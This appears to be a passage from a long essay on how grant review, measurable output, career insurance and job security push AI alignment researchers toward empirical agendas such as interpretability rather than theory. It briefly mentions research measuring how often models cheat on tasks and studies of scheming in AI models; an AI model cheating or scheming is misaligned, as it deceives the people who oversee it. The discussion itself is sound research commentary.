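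Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. A grantmaker who sends an agent foundations proposal to another theorist may therefore get a better-informed opinion but also a lower score. The scores for novel work weren't necessarily wrong, since unusual proposals may fail more often.

Reviewers seem to focus more on a proposal's risks than on its promise. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) gave reviewers fictional comments on proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses that the comments described. The risks predicted reviewers' scores better than the proposals' strengths did.

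The closest parallel to Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob, in which funders renew the person with results, is a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined renewals of more than 100,000 of the agency's main research grants. They used four signs of risk:

- extremely good or bad outcomes
- work that disrupted earlier research
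- a change from the investigator's previous topics
- work that stood out from the crowd in its field

By all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, even after the economists adjusted for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators, which fits the prediction that unusual work is most dangerous early in a career. These results are some of the best evidence that funders penalize people for unusual work, though they don't by themselves show that reviewers thought those people less able.

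No one knows whether the penalty begins with a scientist's first application. Azoulay (2023) proposed that NIH use its records of all applications to find out. Stephan and Franzoni (2023) point out that outside researchers can see only funded proposals, and that studies of this kind rely on indirect measures of risk. If the most unusual applicants never got a first grant, the renewal figures would not include them.

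Scientists don't always prefer safe projects, however. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists typically prefer to fund proposals that reviewers disagree about. This preference was strongest among those who knew most about a proposal's subject, and it weakened but didn't disappear as budgets got tighter.

An agency can still favor conventional work if it averages reviewers' scores. Suppose two reviewers give an unusual proposal a 9 and a 3, and both give a conventional one a 7. The conventional proposal wins with an average of 7 against 6, even if both reviewers would have been glad to see the unusual one funded. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the evidence, judged that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

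### Judging plans and judging results

Recognition for finished work can also come slowly. In a 2017 study of scientific papers published in 2001, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan counted a paper as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%, but less likely to be there in their first few years. An evaluator who looks at a fellow's citations after one year would tend to miss this kind of success.

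Scientists may take more risks when evaluators judge results rather than plans. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom argued this in 2021, starting from the idea that reviewers value research that changes people's minds. When reviewers judge a plan, they don't expect the results to surprise them, even if a researcher with unusual beliefs does.

Suppose reviewers give an idea a 10% chance of being right and the researcher gives it 60%. Reviewers will change their estimate by 90 percentage points if it proves right and by 10 if it proves wrong. The researcher therefore expects an average change of 58 points, while the reviewers expect 18. Both give a second idea a 50% chance, so testing it will change the reviewers' estimate by 50 points either way. A researcher who expects reviewers to judge the results will therefore choose the first idea, even though reviewers who judge the plans will fund the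 second.

Applicants seem to know this. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five European project grants with three Spinoza prizes, which honor Dutch scientists for past achievements. The grant projects included risky elements, but applicants kept these out of the core so that their failure wouldn't endanger the rest. In interviews, scientists explained this as a response to highly selective review. Ruth could do the same by proposing four interpretability experiments and one attempt at a theory, though the theory would get perhaps a fifth of her time.

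Judging research by its results helps unusual work only if reviewers can recognize a good result. In the example above, an experiment settles whether the idea is right. There may never be such an experiment for a new definition of agency, in which case its author has to persuade reviewers by argument both before and after doing the work.

### What alignment funders can assess

In a 2025 essay on using AI systems to do alignment research, Carlsmith compared how easily different kinds of research can be evaluated. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks, and anyone can see whether the number has improved. Carlsmith thinks most empirical alignment research is more like ordinary science, where evaluators may disagree about what an experiment means but can run another one. Evaluators of conceptual research, such as a new theory of agency or an argument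 that a safety method will fail on future systems, can only think and argue.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. Mathematics helps only partly, because a reviewer can check that a theorem about agents follows from its assumptions but still has to decide whether any real AI system satisfies them.

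He still thinks that building safe superintelligence will require more conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that researchers can first build AI systems able to do expert alignment research without major conceptual advances. He counts the first debate proposals, from 2018, as conceptual work, although researchers have since been able to test such ideas on real models. A grantmaker who had insisted on strong experimental results in 2018 might have rejected debate.

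Funders pay for some theory. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for research in 21 areas. Carlsmith cites this call for proposals as an illustration of empirical alignment research. Most of the areas were empirical, but they included theoretical study of what models tend to learn in training and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened that summer, invited work in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory as well as experiments.

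Even when a call for proposals invites theory, grantmakers may favor other work. Open Philanthropy asked applicants to begin with an expression of interest of no more than 300 words. That is enough to describe an experiment, but it's hard to defend a new definition of agency that briefly, so grantmakers may rely on the applicant's record. In a forum discussion of alignment funding, one participant who had talked with grantmakers thought most of them decided on superficial markers and rarely looked closely at technical details. The funders interviewed in 2024 also said they wanted fewer speculative agendas, so they may have been reluctant because of the topics themselves, not only because of what they could measure.

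Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) The total covers nonprofits, universities and individuals, but doesn't show how theorists fared. Success rates for theoretical and empirical applicants with similar records would be more informative, especially at renewal, when the empirical researchers would usually have more measurable output.

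### Publishing outside peer review

In most sciences, a grantmaker who can't judge a paper can check whether a respected journal accepted it. Alignment researchers often post their work as preprints or on forums such as LessWrong instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Conference reviewing also has a poor reputation in machine learning, partly because overworked reviewers have started using ChatGPT to do their reviews.

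Other reasons for not publishing have less to do with quality. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities usually told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

Self-publication could help unusual agendas. A theorist can post a half-finished idea and get detailed comments within days, without first convincing reviewers who mark down novelty. But grantmakers and employers still have to tell good posts from bad ones, and the substitutes for peer review may be worse. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences if their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get". Likes are even easier to count than papers,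 and they probably favor topics that many people already follow.

Evaluators can also rely on what they know personally about a researcher. Alex Altair, whose group Dovetail works on agent foundations, told Transformer that recruiting was much easier when he already knew the applicant, because he would otherwise have to vet a stranger from the internet. Carlsmith's essay suggests why this might matter most in theoretical research. When the output is hard to judge, evaluators can look instead at how someone works and whether they are honestly trying to get things right, and they know this best about their friends and colleagues. A shortage of measurable output could therefore favor well-connected theorists over unknown ones.

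Staff at AI companies may need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they might not be able to publish. Unpublished work might be easy to judge, but nobody outside the company would see it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in reverse engineering models to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. If he is right, interpretability might have been just as popular had its output been hard to measure.

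### In defense of measurable output

One of the best arguments for judging researchers by measurable results is that personal ties could otherwise influence who gets funded. Transformer reports that funders and researchers in the field share offices, friends and sometimes homes. A newcomer who knows nobody in Berkeley or London can still publish an experiment that strangers can repeat. If grantmakers stopped asking for such results, they might fund brilliant outsiders with strange ideas, but they could also favor their friends.

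Measurable results can also protect researchers from fooling themselves. Some critics compare studies of scheming in AI models to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into the animals' behavior. They worry that people who already expect AI to turn against its makers will make the same error. Researchers who run experiments that could embarrass them have some protection against this, and much more than theorists whose only readers already agree with them.

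*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* argues that outsiders can't observe how risky a project was or how hard the scientist worked on it, so they can't reward either directly. If Ruth has no theorem after two years, the problem may have been very hard, or she may have done very little. A grantmaker who forgave every such failure would encourage bold research but also keep paying people who had stopped trying.

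But measured output protects against these problems only if it is related to quality. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modeled laboratories that never cheat but differ in how careful their methods are. The laboratories that publish most train more students, who copy their methods. Because careless methods produce publishable results faster, they spread, and false findings become more common. Repeating experiments slows this process but doesn't stop it.

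The model resembles some real trends. Newly hired evolutionary biologists at France's national research agency had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Statisticians have complained for more than 50 years that studies in psychology and related fields are too small to detect the effects they look for, and Smaldino and McElreath found no improvement. Alignment researchers work with AI models instead of human subjects, so the details will differ, but Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders kept improving on the usual measures while the team learned little about whether they were useful.

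### Telling a bias from a sensible discount

An unbiased grantmaker may still refuse to fund theory because it is harder to judge. Suppose that in both interpretability and agent foundations, one proposal in five is good. The grantmaker judges interpretability proposals correctly 80% of the time, but agent foundations proposals only 55% of the time. An interpretability proposal that the grantmaker likes then has a 50% chance of being good, while an agent foundations proposal that they like has only a 23% chance. If the grantmaker requires at least a one-in-three chance, they will never fund agent foundations, even though its proposals are good just as often.

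An evaluability bias is easier to detect when the stakes differ. If a good agent foundations project would do three times as much for safety as a good interpretability project, its expected value is 0.23 × 3, or about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for interpretability. A careful grantmaker would now fund it, but a biased one might still choose interpretability, because a project's importance is much harder to assess than whether it will produce a paper.

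Researchers could test whether measurable output wins grants by showing grantmakers invented proposals and asking them to judge separately how likely each one is to succeed, how much success would matter, and whether they would fund it. If grantmakers regularly chose easily measured work over work with a higher expected value by their own estimates, uncertainty about success couldn't explain the choice. They might still be avoiding risk, so the test should include some conventional projects that are as likely to fail as the hard-to-measure ones. It should also have a trusted expert describe the stakes, since a sensible grantmaker will discount an applicant's own claims about a project's importance.

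A simpler experiment would give every grantmaker the same findings, evidence and agenda, but present them to half the grantmakers as one long paper and to the other half as three short ones. If the applicant with three papers got higher ratings, the grantmakers would be giving weight to the number of papers itself.

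## Machine-learning skills as insurance for a career

A researcher may choose an empirical agenda partly because it teaches skills that employers outside alignment will pay for. Most newcomers can't be sure of a long-term job in the field. Someone who spends two years on interpretability and then can't find an alignment job can apply for well-paid engineering jobs, with more to show those employers than if they had spent the two years on definitions of agency.

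### An argument about rockets

This idea came up in 2024 in the comments on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, an essay in which a writer called plex compared interpretability to the American space program. plex suspected that interpretability was growing because looking inside a model might show an AI company where the model is inefficient. plex also complained that many training programs prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs, and added in a footnote that people copy those who visibly do well.

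Several readers doubted the commercial explanation. One thought nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major difference to what models could do. Another guessed that direct commercial benefits accounted for less than half of companies' safety work aimed at preventing an AI takeover, and was skeptical that they explained interpretability's funding.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, proposed a different commercial incentive. He argued that interpretability, more than any other alignment research, trains people to be ordinary machine-learning engineers. He was quite confident that a fair number of young researchers chose it partly for this "career capital", meaning skills and credentials they could use in other jobs.

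The skeptic replied that this could mean two things. Companies might fund interpretability to train people for later commercial work, which the skeptic doubted. Or newcomers might choose it to improve their own career prospects, which the skeptic thought was likely but a very different argument from plex's.

Habryka also defended a version of the first claim. He thought companies liked to sponsor junior interpretability positions because they knew how to evaluate the work and expected some of the people to move into capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. The skeptic didn't believe that anyone at Google DeepMind thought this way about Neel Nanda's stream at MATS, but found it plausible for junior hiring on Anthropic's interpretability team. Habryka conceded that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom, but still expected Google DeepMind to be less happy about its staff mentoring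 fellows if the results didn't impress machine-learning researchers. Neither cited budgets or internal documents, so this part of the dispute rests on their impressions of the companies.

Ruth's decision doesn't depend on who is right about the companies. She can want a fallback whatever her employer's reasons are for paying her.

Another commenter asked why the causation couldn't run the other way. People may choose interpretability when they enter alignment because they already know and like machine learning, not because they want insurance. The two explanations make different predictions about experienced engineers. Someone who has just left a five-year job in machine learning already has a fallback, so the insurance motive gives them little reason to avoid theory. If prior interest drives the choice, the same engineer should be among the most likely to choose interpretability.

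### What a fallback is worth

Suppose a lasting post in empirical alignment research is worth 1 to Ruth, counting pay, interest and the good she expects to do. She has a 40% chance of getting a lasting post with either agenda. If she doesn't get one, her next-best job is worth 0.8 after empirical work and 0.3 after theory.

Empirical work is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.88. If a theory post were also worth 1, theory would be worth only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.58. Because Ruth has only a 40% chance of getting the theory post, it would have to be worth 0.75 more, or 1.75, to make up the difference of 0.30. She could believe that a post in agent foundations was 50% more valuable than one in interpretability and still choose interpretability.

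In general, the extra value that theory needs is the difference between the two fallbacks multiplied by (1 − p) / p, where p is the chance of a lasting post. It shrinks quickly as that chance improves:

| Chance of a lasting post | Value of choosing empirical work | Extra value a theory post needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

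The values are invented, but they suggest that the pull toward marketable skills as insurance should be strongest when people first apply. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety, so a current fellow might be near the third row, although some of those alumni live on temporary grants. An applicant's odds are much worse, because most applicants never get a place, and applicants have to pick a track before they know the result.

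A shortage of theory jobs makes the fallback matter more. If Ruth's chance of a lasting post were 0.4 in empirical work but only 0.2 in theory, a theory post would have to be worth 3.2 for her to choose it. If her fallback were worth 0.8 after both kinds of work, the theory post would only have to be worth 1.2.

This is hedging, not reputational herding, because Ruth isn't trying to protect anyone's opinion of her ability. She would make the same choice if alignment employers thought equally well of both agendas, or if nobody else in her cohort had chosen interpretability. She would prefer the second case, since other fellows with the same skills could compete with her for engineering jobs, whereas a herder chooses interpretability because others have. Yet either motive could leave a cohort with eight people in interpretability and none in agent foundations.

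Skills and reputation are harder to separate when employers treat past work as a sign of talent. In a survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, 32 alumni credited the program with improving their research or technical skills and 30 with strengthening their résumés. Another 24 named professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills are useful even when nobody is judging the person who has them. A stronger résumé helps by changing an employer's opinion, so it involves career concerns, but not herding. The answers don't show why anyone chose an agenda, because they are about the fellowship as a whole and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

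Hedging also can't explain every difference in popularity, because an obscure empirical agenda can teach marketable skills too. Training a strong model on a weaker model's judgments is practical machine learning, but far fewer people do it than reverse engineer models. The insurance motive should make people less likely to choose theory, but it shouldn't determine which empirical agenda they join.

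### Pay and moves into capabilities work

In an early 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that safety staff at the leading companies earn as much as their colleagues, and that a junior software engineer makes around $350,000 a year. He guessed, without private data, that mid-level safety staff earn over $1 million. Among nonprofits, he believed that METR offered more than $300,000 for most roles and that FAR.AI paid research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000. Kidd concluded that people give up pay by joining a nonprofit, not by working on safety.

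If he is right, a researcher can earn a company salary without leaving alignment, as long as companies hire for the researcher's agenda. That salary directly rewards empirical work, and it would attract even people who felt sure of getting a job and didn't need insurance. A study of motives would have to separate the appeal of the salary from the appeal of insurance.

The sacrifice is larger for someone who prepares for alignment research in a doctoral program. One writer estimated in 2023 that spending five years on a $35,000 stipend, instead of earning $123,000 a year as an entry-level engineer, cost $440,000. People who accept such a loss clearly care about more than money, but they may still want to be able to take the better-paid job if research doesn't work out.

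Few fellows seem to have used the fallback by moving into capabilities work. In 2024, one of the 72 alumni (1.4%) who answered the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* described their current work as capabilities work. Two others gave the same answer too late to be included in the statistics. Of these three, one was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did both pretraining and alignment work there, and one worked with safety-related startups at an incubator.

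A count that didn't depend on replies produced a higher figure. Its compiler looked up 647 current and former fellows from nine programs and estimated that about 30 (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. The compiler worked quickly, using AI tools and some subjective judgment. The nine programs also include governance and journalism fellowships, whose members rarely become engineers. If all 30 had come from the 218 MATS fellows in the data, the rate at MATS would have been 14%. The true rate is presumably lower, but it could be several times what the survey found. Neither figure shows how many people took engineering jobs at ordinary technology companies.

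Even if few researchers leave safety, that doesn't refute Habryka, because they can value having other job options without ever using them. Most MATS alumni found work in safety, but many might have chosen a different agenda if they had known they would find it. It would be more useful to know what happened to those who didn't find such work, and whether the former interpretability fellows among them found good jobs faster than the former theorists.

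Newcomers' stated motives give Habryka little direct support. A commenter on plex's post had spoken to a fair number of people who joined the field to work on interpretability, and had the impression that they found it easier to understand than other agendas, with cleaner projects, and that it seemed less weird to academics. plex thought this was a large part of the explanation, and could easily be convinced that this and Habryka's point together were the main explanation. But newcomers who tell colleagues they want to save the world may not mention a plan for leaving. They might also want to avoid looking weird to academics in order to keep an academic career open, or simply because they care about their reputation.

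### Whether engineering skill is still good insurance

How well these skills protect a career depends on demand for engineers, and AI systems now do much of engineers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so this doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of all such work.

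The agents' success also varied greatly by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Employers may therefore have little need for a fellow who has learned to monitor experiments, while the ability to build fast, reliable systems is still scarce. Many interpretability projects on small models would teach more monitoring than system building.

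Anthropic defines AI's acceleration of research as "dramatic" when it makes capabilities improve twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period without much help from AI. The company announced in early November that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an investigation by her colleagues at METR that Anthropic had probably reached it already. If that pace continues, agents may be able to write good inference code before a fellow who starts two years of training now has learned how.

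Companies could respond by hiring fewer juniors. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which is more than the roughly $1,400 in salary per working day for a junior engineer on $350,000 a year, although running the AI costs OpenAI less than the list price. But a company might instead hire more juniors if each could direct several agents and get much more done.

Hiring for safety work was still strong at the start of 2026. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and FAR.AI was doubling, though such employers remained selective. He thought young people might even have an advantage because they were used to the newest tools. He spoke before the doubling that OpenAI measured between March and October, and he was also encouraging listeners to apply to MATS. The insurance depends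 on how easily a fellow who fails to get a safety job could find an engineering job elsewhere, which his remarks don't show.

Kidd expected AI to lower the technical skill needed to contribute to research and to make managers more valuable. He warned that Iterators, who run the experiments, would be left behind if they didn't learn to manage people and AI systems. A theorist can learn to manage too, so this might narrow the gap between the two fallbacks.

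That gap determines how strongly the value of insurance favors empirical work. If automation lowers Ruth's fallback after empirical work from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves her fallback after theory at 0.3, a theory post needs to be worth only 0.30 more than an empirical one, down from 0.75. But if her chance of a lasting post also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25, the figure rises to 0.60. If automation lowers both fallbacks by the same amount, engineers are poorer but have no more reason to choose theory.

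### Watching agenda choices when pay changes

A sudden change in outside pay would be a good test of the insurance motive. If fellowship applicants are hedging, a sharp rise in salaries for junior machine-learning engineers should lead more applicants to choose empirical tracks, even if the alignment agendas look no more or less promising than before. The shift should be largest among applicants with no industry experience, who have the most to gain from a fallback. If applicants with industry experience shifted just as much, a common cause such as an exciting new result would be a better explanation.

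The 2025 bidding war for AI talent is a possible test case, but the largest offers went to established researchers, and it is unclear how much the bidding raised the pay available to fellows who fail in research. Companies' alignment teams also pay market rates, so a rise in outside pay makes their jobs more attractive. To account for this, a study could look separately at applicants who say they would never take a company alignment job but would go into ordinary engineering if they had to leave research.

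Automation offers another test, because agents are taking over some engineering tasks much faster than others. Hedgers would probably move toward projects that teach what agents still do badly, such as building large systems, and away from projects that mostly involve running routine experiments. Applicants who choose interpretability because they enjoy it or think it matters most would not have this reason to switch. MATS could look for this shift by comparing how applicants in successive cohorts rank its streams, as long as it also asked them which skills they expected employers to want.

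## Whether secure jobs lead to more unusual research

If job insecurity makes researchers conform, they should do more unusual research once they can't be dismissed. American universities offer a rough test of this, because a new professor usually works for about six or seven years and then either gets tenure, which is a job for life, or has to leave.

### Before and after tenure

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. They tracked each professor's papers from five years before tenure to five years after by combining staff lists covering about 314,000 academics with personnel records from two universities, three databases of publications and grants, and a collection of dissertations.

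The professors' publication output rose as the tenure decision approached and typically peaked the year before it. Output then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. The change came at tenure whether a professor was six or fourteen years past the doctorate, so age alone doesn't explain it.

Professors' research also became somewhat more unusual after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues called a paper novel if its references combined journals that scientists rarely cite together. For a given professor working in the same subfield, a paper written after tenure was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was 0.7 points. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic within five years, but almost all of them also kept an old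 one.

Meanwhile, fewer of their papers became hits, defined as the top 5% by citations for their subfield and year. More novelty and fewer hits are what one would expect from people taking bigger risks. But hits could also have fallen because of how universities choose whom to promote. For example, if each paper has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, professors write ten papers before the decision, and universities promote only professors with at least two hits, then those promoted will have an average hit rate of 23% before tenure. Their rate will fall to about 10% afterward even if they don't change how they work.

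The timing of the change in novelty also weakens the case that job security caused it. Publication rates turned sharply at tenure, whereas novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break. Papers take years to finish, so a delayed effect is plausible, but professors also gain students, money and experience during those years. Fund managers chose less conventional portfolios as they got older without receiving anything like tenure. Tripodi and colleagues describe their finding on novelty as a correlation.

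The main sample also leaves out everyone who failed to get tenure. If some of them failed because their work was too unusual, the study is missing the people whom insecurity hurt most. Tripodi and colleagues did compare about 1,500 of the professors with similar graduates who had not received tenure, and made other comparisons with graduates who had moved to Europe or government laboratories. None of these groups showed the same sharp turn. But these comparisons mostly covered how much people published, so they are less informative about novelty.

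When professors started a new topic after tenure, their papers on it became hits more often than their later papers on old topics. This may be because some of them had run out of good ideas on their old topics, in which case they might have switched even without tenure.

### Grants that forgive early failure

Tenure removes nearly all risk of dismissal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, gives biomedical scientists more limited security. It appoints them for years at a time, lets them choose their projects and tolerates early failure, but reviews their work before renewing the appointment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a defined project and is less forgiving if the project fails.

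In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared how the work of two groups changed: HHMI investigators, and scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who had most resembled the investigators before the investigators were appointed.

HHMI investigators published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, defined as papers cited less than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work, adjusted for age. Since flops rose about as much as total output, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became top hits rose by about 40%.

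The flops are still important evidence against the idea that HHMI merely picked scientists who were about to improve, since one would expect such scientists to have fewer flops. Fame could also account for some of the extra hits. *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers* (Petersen, Fortunato and colleagues, 2014), a study of 450 scientists, found that new papers gained citations about 66% faster when their author had ten times as many citations overall. This advantage disappeared once a paper was well known. But fame should also have turned some flops into more successful papers, so it can't easily explain why both hits and flops increased.

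HHMI grants are larger than NIH grants and come with fewer conditions, so it is hard to tell how much their length matters. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of money and time by asking 4,175 US professors to imagine receiving a grant. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list that included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

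A longer grant made professors more willing to take risks only if they already had tenure. Doubling the grant's length raised the share who chose riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. Professors without tenure may face a review of their whole career before the grant ends, and a longer grant doesn't postpone that review.

The overall effects were small. Lengthening or enlarging a grant by 15% to 30%, a more realistic change, moved professors' choices by only one or two points. Larger grants also led them to expand existing projects, while smaller grants led more of them to explore. Only about 3% of the professors Myers and Tham contacted finished the survey, and people may behave differently with real money. Still, the results suggest that just adding a year to a grant won't get a funder much bolder work from researchers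 without secure jobs.

### Why complete security creates another problem

Permanent security could weaken the incentive to work. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom model how this would harm a scientific community that can see researchers' results but not their effort.

In one of their examples, a scientist who works as hard as possible chooses how risky a project should be. A project with a risk of 0.5 has a 50% chance of producing nothing publishable, and is worth 0.5 on average if it produces something. Its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, the highest possible. A project with a risk of 0.2 would succeed more often, but its expected value is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

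If the community could see how hard scientists worked, it would pay everyone who made a full effort 0.25, whatever their results. In the model, a scientist's satisfaction is the square root of pay, minus 0.1 for the effort, so it would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. But if nobody can see the effort, a scientist who does nothing gets the same pay and a satisfaction of 0.5, so everyone has a reason to stop working.

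The community therefore has to pay more to people who publish. Failure then means lower pay, so scientists choose safer projects. The community can restore some of the incentive to take risks by paying extra for major discoveries, but then more scientists end up with very little. In the example, the arrangement scientists like best produces research worth 0.203 per person, about 19% less than the maximum.

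Full protection works again if someone can observe effort, even if they can't tell how risky the project is. Gross and Bergstrom think this seldom helps in universities, where supervisors mostly reward people for what the wider field thinks of their results. It could help more in a small alignment group. A research lead who talks to Ruth every day, unlike a grantmaker who reads one report a year, could keep paying her through a failed project without wondering whether she had stopped trying. Ruth would be less secure if she left, since her next employer wouldn't have seen how hard she worked.

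The danger that secure researchers will stop working may also be smaller than the model implies. In the model, all scientists are alike and each has a single project. In the tenure study, only a tiny fraction of professors stopped publishing after getting tenure. Universities may have selected people who would have kept working anyway, or professors may still have wanted grants and respect. Alignment researchers who expect a catastrophe have a further reason to keep working.

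### Who reaches a secure job

Secure jobs won't produce much unusual research if the people who get them have little interest in it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses simulations to show how cautious research can spread without any scientist choosing it to protect a career. Laboratories that try risky projects earn credit less often when those projects are hard to fund and publish, so fewer of them survive to influence the next generation. By the time universities grant tenure, many of the boldest researchers may have left. In the same simulations, risky laboratories do better if the rewards for their rare successes are large enough.

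Temperament probably matters too, and may keep some professors cautious after tenure while leading some fellows to take risks on a three-month grant. Professors who take more risks in their personal lives also tend to see their research as riskier, according to *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023).

People also take scientific risks for reasons other than security. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that scientists in biomedicine and chemistry mostly avoided risky, potentially important projects, but took more risks than they would have if they had only wanted citations and a stable career. Prizewinners used rare, risky strategies more often than other scientists. This doesn't show that taking risks was a good career choice, because successful risk-takers are easier to find in such data than unsuccessful ones.

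### How long alignment researchers can rely on a job

Most newcomers to alignment have nothing close to the security of a professor.

| Position or funding | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| MATS fellowship | 12 weeks |
| MATS extension | 6–12 months |
| MATS residency | 6–24 months |
| Typical research grant at a large US university | About 3 years |
| Staff job at a nonprofit or company | Often no fixed end, but the employer can close the project |
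| Tenure-track professorship | About 6 or 7 years before the decision |
| Tenured professorship | Usually until retirement |

A staff job can offer a secure income without guaranteeing that a researcher can keep pursuing the same agenda. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, less than a year after announcing it. Some of the researchers could move to other teams, but not necessarily to the same work. Nonprofits depend on donors and can also change course, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. Tenure is unusual because it protects both a professor's salary and the freedom to choose a topic, although an expensive topic still needs grants.

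Companies once competed with universities partly by offering research freedom. According to Transformer, DeepMind gave researchers time in the early 2010s to pursue alignment and interpretability, with more resources and prestige than universities could provide. But a company can withdraw this freedom more easily than a university can revoke tenure.

Government jobs can be attractive for reasons besides security. *Reflections on AISI* describes working at the UK's AI Security Institute as the best job the writer had ever had. The writer still left this established employer after two years to return to California with family and start a nonprofit for alignment research, a riskier venture. This is weak evidence of a preference for risk, since the move was for family reasons and the writer was senior enough to plan a new organization.

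David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, chose a university over a company. In *AI x-risk reduction*, a post about that decision, he wrote that he had discussed the question with many people and generally found his arguments for academia stronger than theirs for industry. He later weakened this to the claim that people tended to come away from these conversations thinking more highly of academia. He was not very confident even of that and acknowledged giving no evidence for it.

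Other people on the same forums were less hopeful. One described an academic career as a 10-to-15-year gamble, with little chance of doing directly useful work before tenure. Another doubted that a doctoral student could publish enough pure theory about existential risk to fill a dissertation, and expected universities to prefer topics such as interpretability. If they are right, people who want to work on agent foundations would have to spend a decade on something else before they were free to do it. By then they might have lost interest, or built a laboratory that depends on their other work.

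A professor's job security also doesn't protect the lab's students and junior researchers. A tenured professor can keep their job after five years without a result on the theory of agency, but a student who spends those years on it may not find one, so a considerate professor might give students safer projects. Students do much of the work in laboratory sciences, so tenure may not make a lab's research much more unusual.

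Many of the researchers with the best chance of a secure academic post also leave before they get one. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citation counts. The two groups differ in both career length and citation counts, so the figure doesn't show how much each one matters.

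The economist Bharat Chandar and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier stayed in academia while friends and colleagues left for AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they acknowledged what outsiders give up. Company researchers can use models months ahead of those available to the public, and at OpenAI, AI agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. An alignment researcher who needs to study the newest models could find a tenured job secure but much less useful than a job at a company.

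Pay is another reason to leave. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates that raising an average academic's salary from near the bottom of the range to near the top would increase their satisfaction by about 60%, while a similar rise in guaranteed research funding would increase it by only a few percent. These estimates come from a model of professors' choices, and a fellow with three months of funding would probably value a guarantee more. But if alignment researchers have similar preferences, a university that offers long-term funding at a modest salary will have trouble competing with a company.

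### What secure researchers have chosen

Some famous professors have used their position to work on unusual approaches to AI safety. Stuart Russell, who has taught at Berkeley since the 1980s, proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn this by watching them. Yoshua Bengio turned to safety in 2023 after decades of work on deep learning. He now wants to build AI that explains the world and makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

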